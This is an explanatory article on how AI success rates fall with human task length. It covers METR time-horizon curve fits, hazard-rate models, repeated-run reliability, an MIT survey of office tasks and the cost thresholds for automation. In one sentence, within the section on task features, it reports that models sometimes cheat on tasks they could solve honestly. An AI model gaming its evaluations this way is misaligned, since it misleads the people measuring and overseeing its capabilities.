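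Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on families of tasks left out of the fit, using four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 combinations. Barry had also tried splines, with less success. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because he fitted a separate spline for each AI system, which left little data for each one.

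Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest systems, the two new curves and the shared-slope curve nearly coincide, so including the flat stretch changes past time horizon estimates more than current ones.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores α from their second model. After they stretched and shifted the scale, the scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own time horizons did. METR's plot may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well, even where it is wrong about how long humans take on tasks that a system completes half the time.

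### Does the shape change as models improve?

If a success curve keeps its shape and only moves toward longer tasks, the horizons at all success rates double at the same pace. Ord points out that METR's original data fit this pattern, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, presents this match as a puzzle. In 2025, Ord proposed that the hazard rate stays constant during a task and halves every seven months as models improve, but any other curve that keeps its shape as it shifts would also produce the match.

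The match doesn't rule out a moderate change in slope. If the log-logistic slope had fallen from 1 to 0.8 over the six years of data, the 80% horizon would have gone from 1/4 of the 50% horizon to about 1/5.7, losing half a doubling out of roughly ten. Its doubling time would have been about 223 days instead of 212, a difference within the 40-day margin of error on METR's figure.

Slopes fitted separately to each model do suggest that the strongest models have flatter curves. For the 228 tasks, Zhao's estimates correspond to a slope of 0.87 for Claude 4 Opus, 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports a similar but very noisy trend among earlier models. It also estimates that the slope for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as flat as the slope for METR's human participants.

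Some of this flattening probably comes from the tasks and the fitting method. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 correspond to a slope of 1.11 on METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks and 0.79 on the later one. Opus 4.6's slope depends heavily on its failures on easy tasks. Its 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of about 70 minutes imply a slope of 0.6, but when Barry counted its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the new horizons implied a slope of more than 0.9.

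The Weibull fits show no clear drift in κ. Ord describes the κ values as clustered around 0.6, with little change over the years, while the other parameter, which sets the time scale, accounts for the progress. Hamilton found no correlation between κ and model size, though he cautions that the data are limited, especially for older models that failed almost every task. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, more human κ because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon only average. He was puzzled that the estimate came out close to that of other AI systems, and he suspects noise. The model thus has a human-like curve in the log-logistic analysis but an ordinary AI curve in the Weibull analysis.

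The shared slope predicts well, which also favours a stable shape. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed Barry's result, with the shared slope beating separate slopes on 11 of their 12 scores. The models' slopes could still differ somewhat, because the result shows only that errors in estimating each slope separately hurt the predictions more than ignoring the differences does.

The success curve against human time can change shape as systems improve, even if the slope against difficulty stays the same. As a system's 50% horizon crosses the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, it can grow tenfold with little gain in ability, while an 80% horizon still below two minutes hardly moves. This widens the gap between the two horizons, which narrows again when the 80% horizon reaches the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in METR's suite couldn't contain another flat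 stretch, or an unusually steep one.

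## What an average curve hides about single tasks

A system that completes half of all two-hour tasks might complete each of them half the time, or it might always complete the same half. The success curve is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires running each task several times.

| | Every task has a 50% success rate | Half the tasks always succeed, half never |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
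| Two runs both succeed | 25% | 50% |
| All eight runs succeed | 0.4% | 50% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | 99.6% | 50% |

In the first case, you couldn't rely on a single run of any task, but retrying would nearly always work if you could recognize a success. In the second, you could find out which tasks the system can do and rely on it for those.

Real systems lie in between, and two systems with the same average can differ widely in how their successes are spread across tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on 45 auditing tasks, with eight runs per model on each task. In each task the model fills in a spreadsheet about an invented company and passes only if it satisfies every applicable item on a checklist. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed about 29% of their runs, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of the tasks, while Kimi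 K3 did so on none. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of its runs, and it passed all eight on 44% of the tasks. If it had had a 69% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight on only about 5% of them.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes using this kind of gap, here between 44% and 5%, as a quick test of whether repeated runs behave like independent draws with the same chance of success. The test doesn't identify the cause of the gap. The tasks may differ in difficulty, or runs of the same task may share something else, such as a cached state.

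Repeated runs of a METR task also have the same outcome more often than a success curve predicts. Nguyen and Fithian looked at each set of runs by one AI system on one task and found that in 83% of the sets, the runs either all passed or all failed. The expected share would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the log-logistic curve with a shared slope gave the right success rate for every task. The expected share is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system. At a success rate of 99%, for example, eight independent runs all succeed 92% of the time.

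Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length probably explain part of the extra agreement. Nguyen and Fithian also allow for agreement beyond what a task's overall difficulty explains, since a particular system may be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Agreement between runs also varies by benchmark. In tests at Princeton, agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and pass@m was well above pass^m for every model.

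### Why a constant hazard can look like a falling one

Heterogeneity is the variation in difficulty among tasks that take humans the same time. It makes runs of the same task agree, and it also changes the shape of the average curve.

Suppose a system has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The last column of the table is calculated as if the average curve described a single task in progress.

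| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.8% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 2.9% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 1.4% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 0.8% |
| 8 hours | 50% | practically 0 | 25% | 0.7% |

The chance of failing in any five minutes stays at 0.7% on an easy task and 11% on a hard one. When the two kinds of task are averaged, the chance appears to fall to an eighth of its starting value, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. Demographers see the same effect in mortality. The frailest people tend to die first, so a population's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk.

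### Which hazards could produce a given curve

Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and in November 2026 Zhao worked out exactly how much it matters. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and a system completes it with probability

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

During a task, the hazard is constant if the within-task shape k = 1, rises if k > 1 and falls if k < 1. Z varies from task to task, but its distribution is the same at every task length.

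The success curve is the average of p over all values of Z. In the simplest case, Z has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most tasks are fairly easy and a few are several times harder. Writing u for (t/s)^k, the average is

∫₀^∞ e^(−z) e^(−zu) dz = 1 / (1 + u) = 1 / (1 + (t/s)^k)

This is a log-logistic curve with a slope of k. A system with a constant hazard on every task can therefore have a log-logistic average curve with a slope of 1, even though its curve for each single task is exponential.

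If some tasks are even more extreme in difficulty, the average curve is flatter still. Zhao proves that a log-logistic average curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k ≥ β, but not from a smaller k. This lower limit on k comes from very short tasks. As task length t shrinks, the average failure rate can't fall faster than t^k, whatever the spread of difficulties. On a log-logistic curve it falls as t^β, so β can't exceed k.

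| Slope of the log-logistic curve | Possible hazards within tasks |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | falling, constant or rising |
| Exactly 1 | constant or rising |
| Above 1 | rising |

You can tell which row applies by comparing a model's 80% and 50% horizons. The slope is at most 1 if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Most of the newer models METR has tested are in the first row, where the curve doesn't show whether the hazard on a single task rises or falls.

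The same limit holds for Weibull curves, with κ in place of β. Hamilton's κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models therefore show only that k is at least that large, so Ord's conclusion that hazards fall during a task doesn't follow. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't change this. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard but very different difficulties, the fitted κ was 0.53.

### What a second run adds

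Two independent runs of the same task both succeed with probability p². In Zhao's model,

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

Requiring two successes thus has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. This factor doesn't depend on Z, so it also applies to the average. If S(t) is the single-run success curve, the curve for two successes is

S(2^(1/k) t)

With human time on a log₂ horizontal axis, where each unit is a doubling, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k units.

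All four rows of the next table have the same single-run curve, a log-logistic with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Within-task shape (k) | Shift (1/k) | Length at which both runs succeed half the time | Both runs succeed on a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 1.25 | 50 minutes | 33% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 1 | 60 minutes | 36% |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 0.5 | 85 minutes | 43% |
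| Infinite (each task always or never succeeds) | 0 | 120 minutes | 50% |

When k is large, success on a single task drops steeply with length. At any given length, most tasks are then either well within the system's ability or well beyond it, so repeated runs of the same task agree more. The average curve is flat only because the drop comes at different lengths for different tasks.

The test doesn't assume that single tasks follow the Weibull formula. Zhao shows that if the average hazard from the start of a task never rises, the shift must be at least one doubling at every length. A shift clearly below one doubling is therefore evidence against both constant and falling hazards.

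The same reasoning applies to more than two runs. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao reports, measured the pass^4 horizon, which is the task length at which the systems METR tested have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. Averaged over the models, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in the older METR release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. A two-hour single-run horizon would shrink to about 51 minutes.

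If the hazard in Zhao's model were constant, the horizon would be a quarter as long, or 30 minutes. The measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría treats these ratios as a measure of reliability and doesn't draw conclusions about how the hazard changes during a task.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao estimated 1/k from both public releases of METR's individual results, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second estimate doesn't independently confirm the first.

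In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above one. METR's repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that hazards fall during a task, although they don't rule out falling hazards for every model. There is some evidence that hazards rise for models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. GPT-5's estimated 1/k was 0.27 (interval 0.12 to 0.48) in the older release and 0.46 (0.27 to 0.76) in the newer one, corresponding to k values of 3.7 and 2.2.

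The next table counts the models with long horizons whose interval was entirely below one.

| Runs and tasks included | 170-task release | 228-task release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

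The last two rows weaken the case considerably. Splitting the tasks widens the intervals because each group has fewer tasks, but it also changes the estimates. Across all the models Zhao could analyse in the newer release, the median 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Both groups are closer to a constant hazard than the combined data, so some of the apparent rise may come from mixing two kinds of task.

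That can happen because the method assumes that tasks of different lengths are otherwise comparable. METR's shortest tasks are single steps and its longest are research projects, and the long tasks more often have estimated times. When the mix of tasks changed with length, a true shift of 0.5 came out as 0.70 in one of Zhao's artificial examples and as 0.32 in another.

The analysis also requires runs of the same task to be independent of each other. If runs launched together share a server fault, they will fail together, and their agreement will look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using pairs of runs from different batches, where batches are groups of runs separated by at least an hour. The extra correlation within batches was close to zero in both releases, but the test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.1. To bring a long-horizon model's estimate up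 to a constant hazard, the leftover correlation would have to be at least 0.26 in the newer release and 0.57 in the older. The data for the older release were too uncertain to rule out even a correlation of 0.57.

Other errors can have the opposite effect and make the shift look too large. The analysis can only use tasks that METR ran at least twice, and these may not be typical. In Zhao's artificial examples, a true shift of 1 was estimated as 1.14 when harder and longer tasks were more likely to be included, and as 1.73 when easier and shorter ones were. Such errors could hide a rising hazard. Ordinary measurement errors in human times also inflate the shift. When Zhao tried to remove them, the median estimate for the long-horizon models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older. If the errors followed a different pattern, they would leave the shift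 unchanged, and this correction would go too far.

A third run partly tests the formula, because requiring three successes should shift the curve log₂ 3, or about 1.58, times as much as requiring two. The results for two and three runs disagreed significantly for 5 of 20 AI systems in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older. That is more than chance would produce, so the formula doesn't describe every AI system well.

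Even if k is above 1, the hazard may not rise while an agent works. Inferring a rising hazard from k relies on the prefix assumption, which treats a longer task as a shorter one that continues. A two-hour task might instead be more than twice as difficult as a one-hour task from the first minute. Experiments that lengthen a single task did find that success rates fall more steeply than a constant hazard allows, but the tasks were artificial and repetitive. Zhao suggests testing this on real tasks by cutting them off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

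### A typical task and a random task

Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also makes an "80% horizon" ambiguous. It could mean the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task picked at random.

Suppose a system has a two-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1 on typical tasks, so it completes a typical half-hour task 80% of the time. Suppose also that half of all tasks are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long. The system then completes 29% of the hard half-hour tasks and 98% of the easy ones, for an average of 63%. Its average reaches 80% only on tasks shorter than eight minutes. On two-hour tasks, its success rates of 9% and 91% still average 50%, so the 50% horizon is two hours whether it is defined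 by typical tasks or by the average over all tasks.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated that making a task one standard deviation harder is equivalent to multiplying its length by 4.7. A task two standard deviations harder than average would be as hard as one about 23 times longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for typical tasks but only 0.8 minutes for random ones. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, it was about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

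METR's fit uses every run on every task of a given length, so the hard tasks already pull the curve down. A METR researcher made this point in reply to Moss, who had argued that METR's figures describe typical tasks and so overstate what systems can do with 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten. That would be a serious error, because someone working through a real queue of tasks faces random ones. Moss then withdrew the claim that the figures are for typical tasks, but still doubted that they properly represent random ones.

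The remaining disagreement is about the size of the gap. A spread of 4.7 seems too small to account for Moss's results by itself. If all tasks had the same slope, this spread could shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of at most 3.7, even if every task were either always or never solvable. In the standard form of the model Moss used, tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones, which may explain some of the rest.

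METR's Alexander Barry agreed that the horizon for random tasks is the right one to report. His own figures are about twice METR's, rather than a tenth of them. They cover only tasks with measured human times, so errors in expert estimates don't add to the apparent spread in difficulty. He said that only about 60% of the estimates he had heard about were within a factor of three of the measured time. Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's model to include errors in human times and found that allowing for errors of this size changed little.

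METR later found that the penalty on steep slopes in its fits had generally lowered 80% horizons. It removed the penalty in March 2026, which tends to move its figures toward Barry's and away from Moss's. Neither side has settled how much of the spread is real, because a task with a wrong label looks the same as one that is unusually hard or easy for its length.

### What makes a task unusually hard or easy

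The relationship between task length and AI success varies a lot with the kind of work. METR found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but much shorter ones for visual computer use. Nguyen and Fithian point out that on video understanding tasks, the time humans needed was only weakly related to AI success.

Differences within software are harder to explain. A popular hypothesis is that agents do best on programming tasks where they can easily check their work and don't need new ideas. METR has speculated along similar lines about MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents do better than on the 228 tasks. MirrorCode's tasks come with precise specifications that an agent can check its work against, but agents may also do better because AI companies already train their models on similar tasks.

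A researcher with access to METR's tasks tested such explanations in 2026 by having GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and answer about 25 yes-or-no questions. The questions included whether

- an agent could check its exact score cheaply and as often as it liked
- the task resembled those that AI models probably train on
- an agent could solve it by combining approaches it already knew
- an agent could easily undo its mistakes
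- the task could be split into parts that each take less than 5% of the total time

The researcher then compared the answers with how far four models' results on each task were above or below their own fitted success curves. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The three factors the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small, uncertain effects, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Among the wider set of factors chosen in advance, only being able to combine known approaches predicted that a task would be easier for AI, and this was barely significant on one of three measures.

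This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. All of the tasks are software tasks with automatic scoring, so they differ little in some of the features that are supposed to matter. GPT-5.4's answers were rough, and errors in human times could hide a real effect. If a model cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, the run counted as a failure, which would make the task look harder than it was. The researcher still suspects that agents do better on tasks that resemble their training or that let them improve a solution in small steps.

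## Flatter curves in broad office work

METR's tasks come from software and neighbouring fields, and a program scores the results. In most offices, a person reads the result and decides whether it is good enough. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech asked people to judge AI answers to ordinary tasks from jobs they had experience in. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* reports a much flatter success curve than METR's. The researchers released a first version of the paper in April 2026 and a much larger one in July.

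### How the survey worked

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. Some examples, with the raters' estimates of how long they take a person:

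- writing three restaurant bills by hand, with different taxes on food and alcohol (5 minutes)
- outlining a video session for a student whose essay is due the next day (30 minutes)
- preparing a 10- to 12-slide status report on a delayed software project (4 hours)
- designing a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturing firm (1 week)

The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each rater had at least six months' experience in the occupation and read five models' answers to the same example, without being told that an AI had written them. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means "minimally sufficient", so the manager could use the answer without edits. An 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better.

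The April version had about 17,200 ratings, covering some 3,400 examples. The July version has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

### A small drop for a tenfold longer task

Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient. The fitted curve is

ln(odds) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

Making a task ten times longer lowers success from 60% to about 53%, a drop of 6.6 percentage points. For the leading models alone, the slope is −0.31 and the drop is 7.6 points. Dividing the survey's overall slope by ln 10 (2.303) puts it on the same scale as METR's slopes. The survey's β is then about 0.12, compared with roughly 0.6 to 1.1 for single AI systems in METR's data.

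A stricter standard lowers the curve without making it steeper. The horizons in the table follow from the fitted curves.

| Standard | Average success | Slope per tenfold length | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | −0.27 | about 100 hours |
| Average worker | 49.7% | −0.26 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Better than average | 27.0% | −0.21 | under 1 second |

When a curve is this flat, a time horizon is not very informative. Raising the standard by one point on the rating scale lowers the success rate by about ten percentage points but makes the 50% horizon about 40 times shorter. The last horizon in the table is far shorter than any task in the survey.

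Success rates also varied by job family, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the text-based part of installation, maintenance and repair. In the July data, longer tasks had significantly lower success rates in about half the families, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39. In the other families, the slope was not significantly different from zero, which may partly reflect small samples. The April data included a much steeper slope of −0.93 for personal care and service, based on 485 ratings.

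Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Larger models outperformed smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones.

### Why the slope matters

Suppose two systems each have a 50% horizon of two hours. One has a slope of β = 1, as is typical of METR's software tasks, and the other has the survey's slope of 0.12. New versions then extend both horizons 16-fold, to 32 hours.

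| Human time | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% | 99.7% | 59% | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 98% | 54% | 62% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 80% | 46% | 54% |
| 80 hours | 2% | 29% | 39% | 47% |
| 800 hours | 0.2% | 4% | 33% | 41% |

On the steep curve, AI goes from failing most eight-hour tasks to completing most of them, while it already completed five-minute tasks fairly reliably and still can't complete 800-hour tasks. On the flat curve, the success rate rises by about eight points at every task length. Mertens and colleagues call the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide.

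The comparison depends on how equal improvement is defined, though. Making the horizon 16 times longer multiplies the odds of success by 16 on the steep curve but only by 1.4 on the flat one. If both systems' odds instead rose by a factor of 1.5, a 50% success rate would rise to 60% on either curve, but the 50% horizon would become 1.5 times longer on the steep curve and about 30 times longer on the flat one.

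### The projection for 2030

To estimate progress over time, Mertens and colleagues added each model's release date to the formula. For the leading models, they got

ln(odds) = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

| Human time | Spring 2024 | Summer 2025 | January 2030 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% | 96% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 71% | 94% |
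| 24 hours | 51% | 63% | 91% |

Their own projection for 2030 is a success rate of 88 to 97% at the minimally sufficient standard, depending on the task's length. The projected range is 85 to 96% for average-worker quality and 78 to 91% for better-than-average quality.

They also express the trend as a halving time for the failure rate, which around December 2024 is 2.2 years for five-minute tasks and 2.8 years for 24-hour tasks. Under the formula, the halving time shortens toward 1.7 years as failures become rare. For a 1.5-hour task, the failure rate would fall from about 35% at the end of 2024 to 6% in January 2030, and would reach 1% only in 2034.

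These projections take a trend observed only from spring 2024 to summer 2025 and extend it over a much longer period. Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow down, but this holds only if progress doesn't speed up instead. A Weibull-type curve gave similar projections, though they caution that other formulas could give quite different dates for very high success rates. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray reports that Mertens also warned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms could automate today. The models in the survey received all the information they needed, which a firm may find hard to gather.

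In the formula, the survey's 50% horizon grows about 22-fold a year, doubling every 2.7 months, while METR's long-run doubling time for software is about seven months. The survey's horizon grows faster only because its curve is so flat. Progress on any given task is slower in the survey, where the odds of success grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, compared with about 3.3 on METR's tasks if β is 1. At these rates, a task would take 6.7 years to go from 20% to 80% success in the survey and 2.3 years in METR's suite. Mertens and colleagues recognize that a flat slope inflates horizon growth, and prefer to measure progress by success rates.

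They argue that a rising tide gives workers and governments time to prepare. The slow rise on each task supports this, because people would see success rates rising well in advance. But the flat slope also means that short and long tasks would become good enough at almost the same time. If an employer needs a 90% success rate, five-minute tasks would reach it in late 2027 on the survey's trend, and 24-hour tasks would reach it in the summer of 2029, less than two years later. On METR's trend, the same 288-fold increase in length would take nearly five years.

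### Slopes in other kinds of work

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's slope and got −1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, about four times as steep as the slope in their own survey. Leaving out the shortest tasks changed it only to −0.99, so the survey's lack of very short tasks doesn't explain the difference. METR's curves for single systems are steeper still, with slopes of roughly −1.4 to −2.5 in the same unit. The re-estimated slope may be shallower than these because it pools weak and strong models.

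METR has compared time horizons across fields, but Mertens and colleagues note that it didn't report the shapes of the curves. The evidence on slopes outside software therefore comes from other researchers, who measured success differently.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some programming. Each problem has a single numerical answer. They measured human time as the average time of the five fastest solvers. Success fell roughly exponentially with human time, though they call the support moderate. An exponential curve is as steep at its 50% point as a log-logistic curve with a β of about 1.4, so success on these problems falls at least as steeply as on METR's software tasks.

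Data from real use look more like the survey. Anthropic (2026) had Claude estimate how long a human would need for each task and whether the task succeeded, using a million conversations in its Claude app and a million exchanges through its programming interface. Most of the data came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success through the programming interface was about 60% on tasks under an hour and 45% on tasks over five hours, according to The Decoder. If typical tasks in the two groups take half an hour and eight hours, β is about 0.2.

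| Kind of work | Who or what judged success | Approximate β |
|---|---|---|
| Project Euler problems | Exact numerical answer | 1.4 at the 50% point |
| METR's software tasks | Mostly automatic scoring | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Tasks sent through Claude's programming interface | Claude | 0.2 |
| O*NET office tasks | Experienced workers | 0.12 |

Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours through the programming interface and 19 hours in the app, compared with two hours in METR's tests of the same model. Anthropic explains the gap by noting that users can split up a long task and correct Claude along the way, and that they bring tasks they expect it to manage. Both effects would also flatten the curve, since people have more reason to split up long tasks or not give them to Claude at all.

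Even in software, success rates don't always fall as jobs get larger. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours of work, and METR's January 2026 note doesn't explain why the correlation is missing.

### What could make the curve so flat

The raters may explain the flatter curves, because the two steep curves in the table come from objective scoring and the two flat ones from judgement. Mertens and colleagues can rule out some versions of this explanation. Raters who passed all four attention checks produced the same slope as those who failed one, and the analysis excludes anyone who failed more. The team also showed the answers in random order, which should spread any effect of tiredness evenly across the models, and found a slope of −0.24, slightly flatter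 than the overall slope. About three quarters of all ratings would have to be pure guesses to reduce METR's slope of −1.08 to −0.27.

General leniency among raters would not explain the flat slope either, since it stays flat at the stricter standards. But raters may be more lenient on longer tasks. Checking a restaurant bill takes a minute, while a flaw in a nine-month training programme might show up only when somebody runs it. The survey has no independent check on the ratings, so this remains possible. However, human judgement can also be stricter than automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole.

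Errors in the human times are harder to dismiss than Mertens and colleagues suggest. Each time is a rater's estimate, and errors in these estimates flatten the curve. To test this, Mertens and colleagues started with METR's slope of −1.08 and added random errors to the times in their own data. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

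That simulation treats the reported times as correct and adds errors to them, but the reported times already contain such errors. If part of their spread is error, smaller errors would flatten the slope as much. A tenth of the reported times are half an hour or less, and a tenth are 25 hours or more. With that spread, a median error of roughly a factor of 2.4 would be enough. Survey answers could conceivably be that far off, since METR's expert estimates probably have a median error of about a factor of 2. Errors would then account for about three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of the reported times, which seems high, but timing errors could well explain part of the flatness.

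Even accurate times may be a poor measure of difficulty, because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are. Mertens and colleagues checked whether mixing models and occupations flattened the curve. Single models' curves were not systematically steeper, and allowing for differences between occupations made the slope even flatter, at −0.17. The survey can't measure the remaining variation among tasks in one occupation, because it doesn't test the same model repeatedly on the same example. But this variation is unlikely to be the main cause of the flat slope. For it alone to flatten a β of 1 to 0.12, one standard deviation of difficulty would have to match the effect of making a task roughly a million times longer, whereas Moss estimated a factor of 4.7 for METR's tasks.

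Mertens and colleagues favour an explanation based on task structure. In their model, the number of steps that must all succeed grows as T^γ, where T is the time a human takes. The number of steps an AI system completes before its first fatal mistake varies from case to case, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. This gives a log-logistic curve with a slope of −γ/σ. The curve is therefore flat if longer tasks add few critical steps or if the point of the first fatal mistake varies widely. The survey measures only the ratio of γ to σ, so its results can't separate these two causes.

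The examples make weak chaining plausible. The five-minute restaurant bills are strictly conjunctive, because one wrong amount makes a bill wrong. One model charged two groups the full price of a portion of calamari when each had only half. The week-long training programme has more parts, but a manager might accept it even if one part is mediocre.

The form of the answers may matter just as much. Whether a task takes a person five minutes or a week, the model writes at most 700 words, and it often only describes the work. In the tutoring example, it outlines the session but doesn't have to teach the student, and in the week-long example, it doesn't have to run the programme. The word limit removes much of what makes a week-long task longer than a five-minute one. Many of the models in the Project Euler data also answered a single prompt, yet their success fell steeply, so asking for a single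 answer isn't enough to flatten a curve.

The survey leaves out longer deliverables and work in which an agent has to act over many steps, so it can't show how much of the flatness would remain without the limit. AI does much worse on complete projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* acknowledges findings that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

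## Which part of the curve decides automation

A 60% success rate, the average in the office survey, can be enough for an employer if someone notices each failure and redoes the work, since this takes only a little time. The same rate can be useless if failures go unnoticed until a customer complains, because one such failure can cost more than AI saved on a hundred successes.

### The reliability threshold

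Suppose a firm lets an AI system try every task of a certain kind, has someone check the result, and has a person redo the failures. Whether this pays depends on

- w, the cost of having a person do the task
- a, the cost of one AI attempt plus the check
- p, the AI system's success rate
- u, the share of failures that the checker misses
- L, the loss from each missed failure

The firm always pays a. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the checker notices, which happens with probability 1 − u, redoing the task costs w. Otherwise the firm loses L. The expected cost per task is therefore

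a + (1 − p) × ((1 − u)w + uL)

AI pays if this is less than w, which means

p > 1 − (w − a) / ((1 − u)w + uL)

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold. If w = 100, a = 10, and the checker catches every failure, the threshold is a/w, or 10%. The firm then breaks even with a system that fails nine times out of ten, because ten attempts cost 100 and, on average, complete one task that a person would have done for 100.

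If the checker misses 20% of failures and each missed failure costs 5,000, the average failure costs 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,080. The threshold is then 1 − 90/1,080, or about 92%. If a missed failure costs 50,000, the threshold is 99%.

| Share of failures missed (u) | Threshold at L = 500 | Threshold at L = 5,000 | Threshold at L = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 13% | 40% | 85% |
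| 5% | 25% | 74% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 100% (no check) | 82% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The last row keeps a at 10, although skipping the check would make AI a little cheaper.

A firm can also choose how carefully to check. If L is 5,000 and a more careful check raises a from 10 to 40 but misses only 2% of failures, the threshold falls from 92% to 70%. At a success rate of 80%, AI costs about 80 per task with the careful check and 226 with the quick one, compared with 100 for a person. Above a success rate of about 97%, the quick check is cheaper, so part of the benefit of very high reliability is that firms can spend less on checking.

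### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that people never fail. Suppose instead that a person gets the task wrong 2% of the time, nobody catches the mistakes, and each one costs as much as a missed AI failure. With L = 50,000, human work then costs 1,100 per task, and the threshold drops from 99% to 90%. The threshold stays below 91% however large the loss is, because a larger loss also makes human mistakes more expensive.

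Human error rates are hard to measure. Epoch AI points out that the people METR paid to attempt its tasks failed about half of the hour-long ones. Many lacked the expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and the pay scheme rewarded quick guesses and giving up early. An employee doing familiar work would presumably fail less often.

The formula also assumes that the checker never rejects good work, but this assumption matters less. If the checker rejects a fifth of the good results, the 10% threshold rises to 12.5% and the 92% threshold to 93%.

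More seriously, u may change as AI improves, since the failures that remain may be the ones that look right. If the success rate rises from 90% to 95% but the share of failures that are missed rises from 10% to 30%, missed failures increase from 1% to 1.5% of tasks. With L = 5,000, the cost per task would rise from 69 to 89 despite the higher success rate.

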